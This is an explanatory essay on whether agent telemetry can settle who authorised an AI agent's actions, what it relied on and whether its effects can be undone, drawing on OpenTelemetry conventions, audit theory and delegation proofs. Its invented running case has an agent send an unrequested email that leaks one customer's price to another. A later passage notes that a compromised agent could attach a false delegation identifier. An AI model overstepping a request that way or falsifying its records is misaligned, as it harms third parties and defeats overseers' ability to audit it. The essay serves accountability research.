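# Observability and reconstructability: can runtime telemetry establish authority, reliance and recovery for AI actions?

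## What does telemetry record, and what does reconstruction need?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model takes actions through other programs and chooses its steps as it goes. A tool call is a request the agent makes to outside software, for example to read a file, change a database entry or send an email. Most software that runs agents can also emit data on which model and tool it called, how long each step took and whether the step failed. Engineers call this data telemetry and use it to keep systems running, find slow or broken steps and control costs.

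After a disputed action, people use the same data to try to find out who gave permission, what information the agent acted on and whether anyone can undo the effects. In software, observability is the degree to which engineers can work out a system's internal state from its telemetry. Reconstructability is narrower. It is whether the surviving evidence is enough to answer a specific question about a past action. A company can monitor its agent closely and still lack the evidence to settle a dispute about a single email.

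In an invented case, Alice, in sales, and Bob, in finance, share an agent that their company has connected to its files, customer database and mail system. Both write to the agent in the same channel about a customer called Harrow. Alice asks it to get Harrow's contract renewal moving, and Bob asks it to sort out Harrow's billing query. The agent takes up both requests in one run. It reads two files, changes the discount in Harrow's customer record and sends Harrow an email that quotes the price another customer, Kestrel, pays. Kestrel complains the next day. Neither Alice nor Bob had mentioned an email, but either task could have called for one.

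### Metrics, logs and traces

A widely used set of formats for telemetry comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* divides telemetry into metrics, logs and traces.

Metrics are numbers aggregated over a period, such as an error rate. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a walkthrough from May 2026, describes two metrics for AI systems, which are how long model calls take and how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) they use. A metric could show that the agent's costs doubled on the morning in question, but it couldn't show anything about the email to Harrow, because aggregation discards individual events.

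A log is a series of timestamped messages from one component. The company's mail server might log that it sent a message at 09:02:12. Log entries are not necessarily linked to a particular request, so an investigator may have to guess which agent run produced that entry.

A trace follows one request through the components that handle it. It consists of spans. Each span covers one unit of work and has a name, a start, an end and descriptive fields called attributes. The table below uses invented values to show how the Harrow run might look as a trace in the style of OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, under default settings. Every span carries the same trace ID, and the attribute names omit their common prefix, `gen_ai`.

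| Span ID | Parent | Name | Start and end (after 09:02) | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | none | `invoke_agent office-assistant` | 00.0–15.1 s | `agent.id`: asst_7; `conversation.id`: conv_31 |
| b1 | a1 | `chat example-model` | 00.1–03.4 s | `usage.input_tokens`: 1,850; `usage.output_tokens`: 64; `response.finish_reasons`: tool_calls |
| b2 | a1 | `execute_tool read_file` | 03.5–03.7 s | `tool.call.id`: call_01 |
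| b3 | a1 | `execute_tool read_file` | 03.5–03.8 s | `tool.call.id`: call_02 |
| b4 | a1 | `chat example-model` | 03.9–11.2 s | `usage.input_tokens`: 6,420; `usage.output_tokens`: 310; `response.finish_reasons`: tool_calls |
| b5 | a1 | `execute_tool update_record` | 11.3–11.6 s | `tool.call.id`: call_03 |
| b6 | a1 | `execute_tool send_email` | 11.7–12.5 s | `tool.call.id`: call_04 |
| b7 | a1 | `chat example-model` | 12.6–15.0 s | `usage.input_tokens`: 6,790; `usage.output_tokens`: 72; `response.finish_reasons`: stop |

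The spans share a trace ID, and the parent field arranges them in a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Traces* explains that a span without a parent is the root and represents the whole operation, while child spans represent operations within it. Here the root is `invoke_agent`, the complete run. Each `chat` span is one call to the language model, and its finish reason records whether the model stopped to request a tool or because it had finished. Each `execute_tool` span is one tool call.

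OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provide tool-call fields for the tool's name, type and description, an identifier for the call, and a class of error if the call failed. A span's status defaults to "Unset", which means the operation finished without an error. An Unset status on span b6 would therefore mean only that the mail software reported no error, whether or not anyone should have sent the message.

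For the run as a whole, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* list the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation, the data source, the model and its settings, and token counts. None of these attributes identifies the person who authorised the run. A developer could add one that does, since OpenTelemetry allows custom attributes and gives a shopper's user ID as an example. However, other companies' tools would not be set up to look for it.

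The table shows that the run took 15.1 seconds, including 7.3 for the second model call. That call's input was about 4,500 tokens longer than the first call's input and output combined, which is consistent with the contents of the two files having gone into the model. The table does not include the files' names or contents, the email's recipient or text, or the old and new values of the discount.

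### What the default settings leave out

These omissions are deliberate. OpenTelemetry's conventions make a tool call's arguments and results "opt-in" and advise against recording instructions, inputs and outputs by default. They cite storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and to user data. Holloran (2026), in the developer's guide *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, adds that a tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. An engineer chasing a slow response loses little without this content, but someone investigating the Harrow email would not find its text in the telemetry.

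OpenTelemetry offers two alternatives. A developer can record the content on the spans, which the project considers best suited to uses such as testing before release. Or the developer can store the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and put a reference to it on the span, which is the recommended pattern for production systems that handle sensitive data. The version of the conventions that the project published before it moved them in mid-2026 did not yet define a common way of writing those references, though the project planned to add one.

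With content capture on, the trace of the Harrow run would contain both requests, the text of both files and the email with Kestrel's price in it. The company could confirm the leak in minutes, but it still could not read directly from the trace which of the two requests the email served. Spans b2, b3 and b6 are all children of the same run, and the parent field records only that nesting. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in general, a trace records what each step did but not what the step relied on, so an investigator has to infer the dependencies.

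Many systems keep only a sample of their traces, so some runs have no trace on record. OpenTelemetry specifies that certain attributes, such as the operation and the model, should be set when a span starts so that sampling software can use them to decide what to keep. A sample is good enough for estimating typical delays, but a dispute concerns one particular run, which may not be in the sample.

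The conventions remain unfinished. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reported in June that version 1.42.0 had moved all the generative AI conventions into their own repository. That repository had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). On 4 December Holloran found that everything in it was still labelled "Development", which means that field names can change. Even so, coding assistants from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic already export telemetry in OpenTelemetry's formats. In October 2026 Anthropic also began a public beta that sends traces from its developer platform to customers' own monitoring tools, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026).

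### Two words from control theory

"Observability" came into software from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as engines and aircraft. Engineers often cannot measure the internal condition of such a system, its state, and must work it out from what goes in and what comes out. For a linear system that moves in discrete steps, the standard description is:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

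y(k) = Cx(k) + Du(k)

Here x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) the input and y(k) the output, and the matrices A, B, C and D describe how the system behaves. The system is observable if any initial state x(0) can be determined from the inputs and outputs over some finite time. Braslavsky's lecture notes, *Observability*, give the same definition for continuous-time systems.

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare express the definition as a calculation. When the outputs y(0), y(1), y(2) and so on are written in terms of x(0), subtracting the part caused by the known inputs leaves Cx(0), CAx(0), CA²x(0) and so on. This gives a set of linear equations with x(0) as the only unknown. The system is observable when enough of these equations determine a single value for x(0).

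Reconstructibility, as control theorists spell it, concerns the other end of the interval: from past inputs and outputs, can an observer determine the present state? Aleixo and Rocha (2007) treat it as a property separate from observability, with its own mathematical test. Every observable system is also reconstructible, because an observer who knows x(0) can run the equations forward to the present. The converse fails, and a very small system is enough to demonstrate it:

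x(k+1) = 0, y(k) = 0

Whatever the initial state, the state is zero after one step and stays zero, so from then on an observer knows the present state without needing the outputs. The observer cannot recover the initial state, because the outputs would all be zero whether it was 5 or −300. The system is therefore reconstructible but not observable. The two properties differ here because the system destroys information as it runs. If A is invertible, each state has only one possible predecessor, so an observer can compute backwards from the present state and the two properties are equivalent.

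Office software destroys information in the same way. When the agent overwrites Harrow's discount, nobody can infer the old figure from the new one, so the old figure is lost unless it was saved in a record.

Questions about a disputed action concern the past, so reconstructability for AI agents is closer to what control theorists call observability than to what they call reconstructibility, despite the similar name. It is also less demanding than observability, because an investigator needs only enough evidence to settle the question at hand, not the agent's entire earlier state.

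### Observability in software

Software engineers use the word more loosely. OpenTelemetry's primer describes observability as the ability to understand a system from outside by asking questions about it, without knowing its inner workings. Under its test, instrumentation is adequate if developers can troubleshoot a problem without adding more. This test doesn't use a matrix to decide whether a system passes, and it is designed for a developer with a fault to fix. The company's agent could fully meet that standard without settling the dispute between Alice and Bob.

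*From Observability to Significance in Distributed Information Systems* (Burgess, 2019) distinguishes tracing, which deliberately records a process as it happens, from diagnosis, which is done afterwards with whatever data can be found. Burgess argues that if the parts of a system report enough information accurately, an investigator can follow the path of events back to its causes. Recovering the earlier state of a component is harder, and Burgess considers it impossible in general. In the Harrow case, good records could therefore establish the order of the agent's steps without recovering the state of any component at the time.

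Burgess also contrasts a checkpoint's log, which lists what passed through one place, with a traveller's log, which lists everything that happened to one item. In 2019, logging systems produced almost only checkpoint logs. The company's file server and mail server are checkpoints. The file server can log that the agent opened a file, and the mail server can log that a message left. Distributed traces, which have since become common for AI agents, are traveller logs, but they follow the request. Kestrel wants to follow its price from the file, through the model and into the email.

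Researchers call that kind of record provenance. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say an agent trace includes the contents of a run, such as instructions, retrieved documents and tool outputs. They define provenance as the typed relations among those items. They also warn that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without providing any support for it.

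### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal of an investigation, which is met when an auditor can establish whether the system kept to policy and, if it did not, who or what is responsible. A system is auditable if it creates, keeps and makes available enough trustworthy evidence to reach that goal. Auditing is the process of working from that evidence to a finding. Nian and colleagues split auditability into five dimensions, which range from whether the actions are recoverable to whether the evidence is intact.

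The practical reason to distinguish auditing from auditability is timing. The company can start auditing on the day Kestrel complains, but the system must already be auditable by then, because nobody can later capture evidence that it never recorded.

The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, since the paper defines accountability as something an auditor can determine from evidence. In ordinary speech the word has a wider meaning, and Kestrel can hold the company to account for the leak whether or not any trace survives. But without records, the company can't divide responsibility internally between Alice, Bob, the agent and whoever connected the agent to the price files.

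*Auditable Agents* opens with a case much like Harrow's, in which an agent reads customer records, sends an email on an employee's behalf and discloses information it should have withheld. The paper's questions are what happened, whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible. The invented Harrow case raises three narrower questions.

**Whose authority did the agent act under?** Authority is the permission behind an action, including who gave it, to whom, for what and for how long. The email might fall under Alice's request, Bob's, both or neither. The company may also have given the agent a lasting grant of authority, called a delegation, when it connected the agent to the mail system.

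**What did the agent and the people around it rely on?** The agent may have taken Kestrel's price from either file or from something it had stored on an earlier day. People also rely on the agent. Bob may have closed the billing query because the agent reported it settled.

The company can restore Harrow's discount if the old figure is still recorded somewhere. The email disclosed Kestrel's price to Harrow's buyer. That disclosure can't be undone, so recovery can only mean compensation, perhaps a new offer to Kestrel.

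## When can a record settle a question of fact?

An investigator works backwards from a record to the events that could have produced it, and several histories may fit. The record settles a question if the answer is the same in every history that fits. Otherwise, the question is undecidable from that record, however long the investigator studies it.

To write this as a formula, let H be the set of possible histories, r(h) the record that history h leaves behind, and q(h) the true answer to the question in that history. The question is answerable from records of this kind if, for every pair of histories h and h′ in H:

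r(h) = r(h′) ⇒ q(h) = q(h′)

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no method of analysis can settle a question from a record alone if two histories with different answers would leave that same record. A rule that uses only the record must return the same verdict for both histories. "Yes" would be wrong for one and "no" would be wrong for the other, so a rule that is never wrong must return "undecidable".

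Here is an invented three-line log of the Harrow run:

```
09:02:03  read_file   harrow_contract  ok
09:02:03  read_file   price_list       ok
09:02:11  send_email                   ok
```

At least three histories fit it:

| What happened | Did the agent open the price list before sending the email? | Did the email quote Kestrel's price? | Did the email serve Alice's request? |
|---|---|---|---|
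| The agent quoted Kestrel's price while working on Alice's renewal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent quoted Kestrel's price while working on Bob's billing query | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent quoted Harrow's own price while working on Alice's renewal | Yes | No | Yes |

The log settles the order of events, because the answer to that question is yes in every row. It can't settle the other two questions. Adding the email's text to the third line would distinguish the last history from the first two, but not the first two from each other.

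The result also depends on H, and therefore on what the investigator knows about the system. If the mail tool could send only fixed templates without prices, the first two histories would be impossible, and the same three lines would show that the email did not quote Kestrel's price. If an employee could have edited the log, H would be larger and even the order of events would be in doubt.

The reasoning in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* predates that paper. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) applies it to rules that allow an organisation to use information only for a certain purpose. An auditor using the 2011 paper's algorithm may conclude that someone broke such a rule only if no permitted behaviour could have produced the log.

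A claim about many actions is harder to confirm than to refute. If a company claims that a person approved every external email, a single unapproved email disproves the claim. To confirm it, as Zhao points out, an auditor also needs evidence that the records cover every email the agent sent.

### Janssen's criterion

The technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, July 2026) sets out what a record must contain before anyone can base a legal finding on it. It covers yes-or-no findings about particular events, but not judgements about a system's general behaviour, such as whether it is fair or robust. Its definition of answerability amounts to the formula above. A question is answerable from a record if some procedure can take the record and return the true answer in every case within the question's scope.

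Under Janssen's criterion, the record must contain both a typing and a relation. The typing assigns recorded events to legal categories, for example by marking a file as protected data or an address as external. The relation connects events to each other or to a permission. It might show that one text derives from another, or that a grant of authority was valid when the agent used it. Janssen accepts any format that contains equivalent information.

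The argument for the criterion rests on four questions that cannot be answered from a bare action log, by which Janssen means a list of each action, its time and whether the system permitted it.

| Question | What a bare log shows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | A message went out | The category of the data, and whether the destination was external |
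| Could a human have intervened? | The action ran | Who had the authority to stop it, and how much time they had |
| Did the information barrier hold? | One agent read something and another sent something | Whether the message derived from what the first agent read, and which side of the barrier each event was on |
| Was delegated authority valid when the agent used it? | The agent used it | The scope of the grant, its start and end, and any revocation |

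To settle the data question in the Harrow case, a record would have to mark Kestrel's price as confidential and Harrow's address as external. To settle the authority question, a record would have to show the agent's permissions at 09:02. A log without them would look the same if the company had withdrawn the agent's email access at 09:00 and the mail system had not yet applied the change.

The four questions do not quite support the claim that every finding needs both a typing and a relation. Janssen's list of minimal additions has two typings and no relation for the data question, and only a relation for the question about human intervention. Crossing a boundary could count as a relation between data and a destination, but if "relation" is that broad, the criterion adds little to the rule that the record must contain whatever the answer depends on. The criterion is more useful as a checklist,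 because system designers can use it to check for two kinds of information that ordinary logs tend to leave out.

### Two permitted actions, one breach

In Janssen's information-barrier case, agent A is allowed to read a deal room, a store of confidential documents about planned transactions, and agent B in the same organisation is allowed to message a trading desk. A reads a document and B sends a message, both within their permissions. There is a breach only if information that A read reached B's message.

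A bare log would contain the same read and the same message whether or not A's reading influenced B. It could still settle the question if the order of events happened to rule out influence, as it would if B sent its only message before A had opened anything. Janssen's definition requires a procedure that works in every case, so a log can fail that criterion and still resolve a particular dispute.

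The strictest way to define the breach comes from computer security. A system has noninterference if secret inputs make no difference to what people without clearance can observe. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why nobody can check this by looking at a single execution. They contrast it with the rule "no network write after a file read", which each execution either obeys or breaks by itself. Noninterference concerns the set T of all the executions a system can produce:

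For every t in T there is a t′ in T that has no secret inputs and the same public events as t.

Whether execution t is acceptable therefore depends on whether another execution, t′, is possible. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule about whole sets of executions a hyperproperty.

Two invented systems show the difference. In the first, agent B sends "sell" every day, whatever A reads. In the second, B sends "sell" if A has found bad news in the deal room and "hold" otherwise. On a day with bad news, A reads the document and B sends "sell" in both systems, so a log of that day's documents and messages would be identical for both, even with their full text. Yet only the second system breaches the barrier, because if A had read nothing, B would have sent "hold" in that system but would still have sent "sell" in the first.

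Observing more executions does not always settle whether a system follows a rule. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) considers rules that require every execution to have a matching partner. It proves that, for a broad class of these rules, no finite set of observed executions can confirm or refute the rule if the monitor has no information about the system, because a later execution could supply a missing partner or lack one itself. The paper's remedy is to give the monitor a model of the system so that it can rule out executions the system could never produce, which makes H smaller in the formula above. The monitor can still return "?" when the model and the observed executions are not enough to decide.

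Engineers can also check something easier than noninterference, which is whether data from the deal room ended up in B's message. Software labels the data when A reads it, copies the label to anything computed from that data, and looks for the label when B sends a message. Because the labels record where the data came from, the log of one execution can be enough to answer the question. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a rule of this kind, under which an agent may send data out only if every recipient has permission to read it. In the Harrow case, the rule would have stopped an email containing Kestrel's price, provided the price still carried its label.

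This easier question is also narrower. *A Type System for Data-Flow Integrity on Windows Vista* (2008) tracks only explicit flows, in which the data itself moves, and not implicit flows, in which a value determines what a program does without being copied. In the second trading system, B's one-word message copies nothing from the deal room, so a tracker of explicit flows would miss the breach.

Language models make tracking harder because they combine everything in their input, so a cautious tracker has to assume that each output may derive from every input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", in which every piece of data eventually has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. The model's input for the Harrow email included both files, so a cautious tracker would label the email with both, whichever the model had used. An investigator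 can rule out a source if its label is absent, at least for the channels the tracker covers, but a label that is present shows only that the source may have contributed.

Newer tools try to narrow down which records an output was derived from. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a method that collects the protected records that could have reached an output, then has a separate language model compare them with the proposed text to catch paraphrases and coded references. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a tool that compares meanings and also tests whether the agent would have taken the same action without a given input. On 400 scenarios they wrote, about 8% of the flows the tool reported were false, and it missed 6.5% of the real ones. Its F1 score, which combines both kinds of error and is 1 at best, was 0.928, against 0.522 for an earlier tool that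 relies on labels and known paths between tools. Even with these results, an investigator should treat a derivation link from such a tool as an estimate.

Janssen limits the criterion to flows that software can capture, so it does not cover a model's internal state or a figure that an employee reads on one screen and types into another.

### What one missing field does

Nian and colleagues prove a related result about rules that a machine can check against the fields of a record. Take the rule "the agent may email an external address only after a person has approved the email", and suppose that the logging format has no field for the recipient. The proof then runs as follows:

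1. List the fields that the rule requires. The recipient is one of them.
2. Pool all the fields that the record preserves, from every step that could bear on the rule.
3. By definition, the rule is decidable only if this pool contains every required field.
4. No step has a recipient field, so the pool doesn't contain one.
5. The rule is therefore undecidable from the record.

The proof does not depend on the number of logged events. The log format records timestamps but not recipients, so more entries in the same format would not identify a recipient.

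The argument depends mostly on the definition at step 3, and the formula at the start of this section gives a reason for that definition. Suppose two histories differ only in whether the agent sent an unapproved email to a colleague or to someone outside the company. The agent obeyed the rule in the first history and broke it in the second, but the log is the same.

The same example also shows that the proposition is too strong if "undecidable" means that nobody could know the answer. If the log shows that a person approved every email before the agent sent it, the agent obeyed the rule, whoever the recipients were. A missing field leaves a case undecidable only if the answer in that case depends on the field.

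Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, treat each fact as true, false or unknown. If a rule requires two conditions and one is false, the rule is broken even if the other is unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of a rule as the log allows and returns the remainder, which contains only the unknown facts. An investigator can use this remainder as a list of evidence to look for. They applied the method to the 84 clauses on sending patient information in HIPAA, the American health privacy law. They estimated that software could check every condition in 17 of the clauses and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. Other conditions, such as whether a hospital believed a death was suspicious, need human judgement.

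An auditor can easily mistake an unknown fact for a violation. Zhao constructed a teaching case in which company policy requires an approved grant for each external email with an attachment. For one email, the agent's log names no grant, and the company has lost the authorisation server's log for that hour. Zhao judges the case undecidable because a grant may have existed. The auditor should report the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

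### Objections to the criterion

Janssen presents the criterion as necessary but not sufficient. A record can have every required typing and relation and still be incomplete, mislabelled or dishonest. Investigators then get a clear answer that may be false.

Janssen also objects that the criterion would be trivial if the records in use already had both features. OpenTelemetry's default settings, which leave out a tool call's arguments, suggest that many do not. Zhao found a similar gap in a September 2026 draft on agent authorisation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient. Nian and colleagues go further, writing that most deployed agent systems cannot support confident answers about what happened and who was responsible. However, their survey counted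 security weaknesses in the code of six open-source projects and did not test the records those projects produce.

Janssen has designed an experiment to test the criterion. Three panels of practitioners in fields such as data protection and audit would answer the four questions about the same cases, drawn from European enforcement actions over automated decisions. The first panel would get a bare action log. The second would get the log and a graph of what derived from what, without legal categories. The third would get a record with both typing and relations. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "cannot determine from this record", and two independent coders would establish the correct answers beforehand. If the panel with bare logs did as well as the panel with full records on questions that depend on a relation, Janssen would consider the criterion false or trivial.

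In the July report, recruitment and panel-size calculations were still pending, and no results appear to have followed by early December 2026. It would not be surprising if the panel with the full records did better, because those records contain the deciding facts by design and the bare logs do not. The panel with the derivation graph could be more informative, since its members might infer the legal categories from context. It would also be useful to know how often experts with a bare log recognise that they can't tell and how often they guess.

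The hardest objection comes from the way courts decide. The formula requires certainty, but civil courts in England ask what is more likely than not. A speech published by the UK Supreme Court recalls a judge in 1974 who described this standard as "odds of at least 51 to 49". A log that fits two histories may still make one of them much more probable. The effect of a record on the odds is:

odds after seeing the record = odds before × P(record if yes) / P(record if no)

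Suppose the company wants to know whether the agent took Kestrel's price from the price list or from notes it had stored on an earlier day. Before anyone looks at the log, the two seem equally likely. The log shows that the agent opened the price list, which it must have done if the price came from there. Suppose it also opens the list in one out of ten runs when the price comes from its stored notes. The odds are then 1 × 1/0.1, or ten to one, that the price came from the list, a probability of about 91%. The question is undecidable under the formula, but the answer is well supported. Janssen writes that a record with neither typing nor relation can raise a suspicion but cannot establish a finding. This is too strict for a court that works on the balance of probabilities.

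Courts also cannot leave a disputed fact at "undecidable". In *In re B (Children)*, a 2008 House of Lords case, Lord Hoffmann said that the law has only two values, 0 and 1. If a judge remains in doubt, the side with the burden of proof loses on that point, and the court treats the fact as not having happened. According to isurv's summary of *Stephens v Cannon*, another English case, deciding a point on the burden of proof should be exceptional. A court must first try to reach a finding and show that it has tried.

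The 91% figure depends on the assumption that the agent opens the price list in one out of ten such runs. The company would have to get that rate from other runs, and courts are often reluctant to decide a case on general statistics alone. Evidence about this run, such as a copy of the agent's stored notes from that morning, would be stronger.

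## Can logs and traces show whose authority an agent acted under?

The company still wants to know whether the email to Harrow fell under Alice's request or Bob's. Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that ordinary telemetry cannot, in general, answer such questions. They also propose and test a remedy. Both work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for collecting and searching logs.

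Their delegations are grants of authority that last across runs, and the agent decides how to use them. In the Harrow case, suppose the company treats Alice's and Bob's requests as separate delegations.

### The proof

The proof uses five objects:

- E is the set of recorded events, such as tool calls.
- R_causal is the set of causal links between events, such as the parent links in a trace.
- attr gives each event's own details, such as the actor, action, resource, time and outcome.
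- D is the set of delegations.
- R_auth pairs each event with the delegation under which the agent carried it out.

Ordinary telemetry contains the events, their causal links and their details. It does not contain R_auth. Mishra and Sharad express this as a function F that takes everything that happened and returns the record:

F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)

The proof then runs as follows:

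1. Take any record with at least two events, and suppose there were two delegations, d₁ and d₂.
2. Choose two different groups of events, S and S′. Each must contain at least one event, but not all of them.
3. In one possible history, the events in S ran under d₁ and the rest under d₂. In another, the events in S′ ran under d₁ and the rest under d₂.
4. R_auth differs between these histories, because S and S′ differ.
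5. F discards R_auth, so both histories leave the same record.
6. No method can therefore recover R_auth from the record alone.

The proof applies Zhao's result about indistinguishable histories to delegations. It assigns each event to exactly one delegation. The Harrow email might have served both requests, but allowing for that only adds histories that fit the records.

### Six events and 62 assignments

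Mishra and Sharad illustrate the proof with six events from one agent that held two delegations at overlapping times. The agent used a file store (Drive), a chat service (Slack) and a shared wiki (Confluence), and its actions fell into two traces, A and B.

| Event | Action | Trace | Grouping by trace | Grouping by tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Read a Drive file | A | d₁ | d₂ |
| e₂ | Read a Slack channel | B | d₂ | d₁ |
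| e₃ | Read a Drive file | A | d₁ | d₂ |
| e₄ | Read a Confluence page | B | d₂ | d₂ |
| e₅ | Post to Slack | B | d₂ | d₁ |
| e₆ | Write a Drive file | A | d₁ | d₂ |

The last column gives d₁ the Slack events, whereas the paper gives it the Drive events. Trace A consists of exactly the three Drive events, so the paper's two groupings are the same and do not illustrate the point. This change fixes the example and does not affect the general proof.

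If d₁ came from Alice and d₂ from Bob, grouping the events by trace puts the Slack post under Bob's authority, while grouping them by tool puts it under Alice's. The telemetry is the same in both cases. Each of the six events can belong to either delegation, so the telemetry fits 2⁶ = 64 possible assignments. Two of these leave one delegation unused, so 62 remain if the agent used both. With 20 events, 1,048,574 would remain.

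An investigator can often learn more by using evidence from outside the telemetry. If only d₂ allowed the agent to post to Slack, e₅ must belong to d₂, and only 2⁵ − 1 = 31 of the 62 assignments remain possible. Some assignments are also more likely than others. If the company's software opens a new trace for each request, the grouping by trace is the better guess. Some questions have the same answer under all 62 assignments. If Alice issued both delegations, every event belongs to a delegation from her, even though the investigator can't tell which one.

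### Shared cause is not shared authority

A trace links each step to the step that caused it, but these links do not by themselves show whose authority the agent acted under. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an audit record for calls between agents that includes the calling task's span "for delegation chains". That field identifies the task that made the call, but if the calling agent held two grants, it does not identify which one the agent was using. The guide's record also has a field for authorisation scopes, which would help if the two grants differed in scope.

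Mishra and Sharad argue that a causal chain and a delegation of authority need not cover the same actions. One delegation can cover actions with no causal link between them, such as searches an agent runs in parallel or a retry it makes the next morning. One causal chain can also run through several delegations, for example when an agent passes part of a task to a sub-agent with narrower authority.

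*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, gives a classic example from computer security. It describes a compiler, a program that translates other programs, which runs with authority from both the user who started it and its own licence to use certain files. Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters" and has no way to keep their authority apart.

The company's agent could end up in the same position. Suppose Bob's role in finance allows the agent to read the price list, but Alice's role in sales does not. The agent opens the list while working on Alice's renewal. The trace correctly links this step to Alice's request, but the permission came from Bob. An investigator who mistook the causal link for a chain of authority would conclude that Alice had authorised the agent to read the list.

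Engineers could instead build systems in which authority has to follow cause. In Gallo's *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), each step i carries a set of permissions Cᵢ. A step is valid only if it continues the step before it and carries no additional permissions:

Cₙ ⊆ Cₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ C₀

A permission missing at the start therefore cannot appear later in a valid chain. Under this rule, the agent could not validly have opened the price list for Alice, because her request never carried that permission. Gallo (2026) adds in *Beyond Proof of Possession* that an agent may present the same key in two requests but be entitled to write a file in only one. Proof that the agent held the key would not distinguish the two requests.

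If a system enforced Gallo's rule, an investigator could follow a trace back to the original request and learn the most the agent was allowed to do. But Gallo acknowledges that ruling out actions outside the chain requires software that checks every access and attributes each one to the right cause. The rule does not help with traces from systems that never enforced it.

### Why session and task identifiers fall short

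Many systems already attach a session or task identifier to each event. Mishra and Sharad argue that, for delegated work, an investigator cannot treat all events with the same identifier as one delegation.

Retries are one reason a search of the original session can miss an email. If the mail server is down, the agent may try again in a new session. Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software across many machines, and its *Observability in Agentic Networking* proposal would have all retries share a trace ID. That would solve this particular problem wherever developers adopted it.

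Sub-agents often run in separate software that opens its own sessions. Nian and colleagues describe a log that contains agent B's call to an outside service but not that agent A gave B the task. They consider tracing responsibility through such chains a largely open problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a longer chain, in which a person's request passes through a coordinating agent, a sub-agent, a retrieval agent and a tool adapter before something gets written. Even if every component has a valid identity and the final write is authenticated, nobody can reconstruct the write's authorisation if no record connects it to the person's task.

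A single identifier also cannot show that one grant of authority derives from another. Suppose Alice's agent gives a sub-agent permission to read the contract until noon. If both agents use the same task identifier, the record does not distinguish this narrower grant from Alice's original one, and if they use different identifiers, the record does not connect the two grants.

The Harrow run has the reverse problem. A session identifier would put all of its actions in the same group, whichever request they served.

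### Why not just record the delegation?

The proof assumes its conclusion, because it supposes that telemetry contains no information about delegations and then concludes that nobody can recover the delegations from telemetry. It no longer applies if developers add a delegation identifier to every event. The importance of the result therefore depends on how often real telemetry lacks this information.

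The attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no field for the person who authorised a run or for a delegation. The Kubernetes proposal is better because it would pass along the identifier of "the user who delegated authority", which would distinguish Alice's requests from Bob's if the software handled them separately. It would not distinguish between two delegations from Alice, and it has no field for a grant that derives from another.

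Agent software has a similar gap. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined the default settings of three popular agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. It found that none of the four made every privileged action attributable to a chain of delegation. The researchers ran a scripted agent in LangGraph but assessed the others by reading code or the specification. A table elsewhere in the paper gives the Model Context Protocol partial credit for this requirement. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product meant to fill the gap.

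Surveys suggest that many companies struggle even to tell agents and people apart. In Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 43% of respondents' organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under human users' identities. An earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey of 285 professionals (2026) found that only 28% of organisations could reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system across all their environments. Companies that sell identity software paid for both surveys and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

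Mishra and Sharad reply to the objection that an identifier alone is not enough. Developers can already send one through OpenTelemetry's baggage, a mechanism that passes small pieces of data from service to service along with a request. In their view this leaves four problems:

- Nothing connects a sub-agent's delegation to the one it came from.
- No rule determines who may create an identifier or ties it to an authenticated person.
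- Different tools may use different words for the same action, so events with the same identifier may still be hard to compare.
- If an event has no identifier, an investigator can't tell whether there was no delegation or whether the software failed to record it.

It matters in practice who is allowed to create identifiers. OpenTelemetry warns that baggage has no built-in integrity checks, so a faulty or compromised agent could attach Bob's identifier to something it did for Alice. The record would then wrongly indicate that the agent acted under Bob's authority.

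These are good reasons to want more than an identifier, but they do not follow from the proof. A plain identifier that every component passed on correctly would be enough to recover the groups. The point about vocabulary is about how easily an investigator can search across tools, and has little to do with who authorised an action.

Recording delegations does not require a new tracing system. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of many agents, repeats the finding that different delegations can produce identical telemetry. It proposes defining delegation data that existing traces and baggage can carry.

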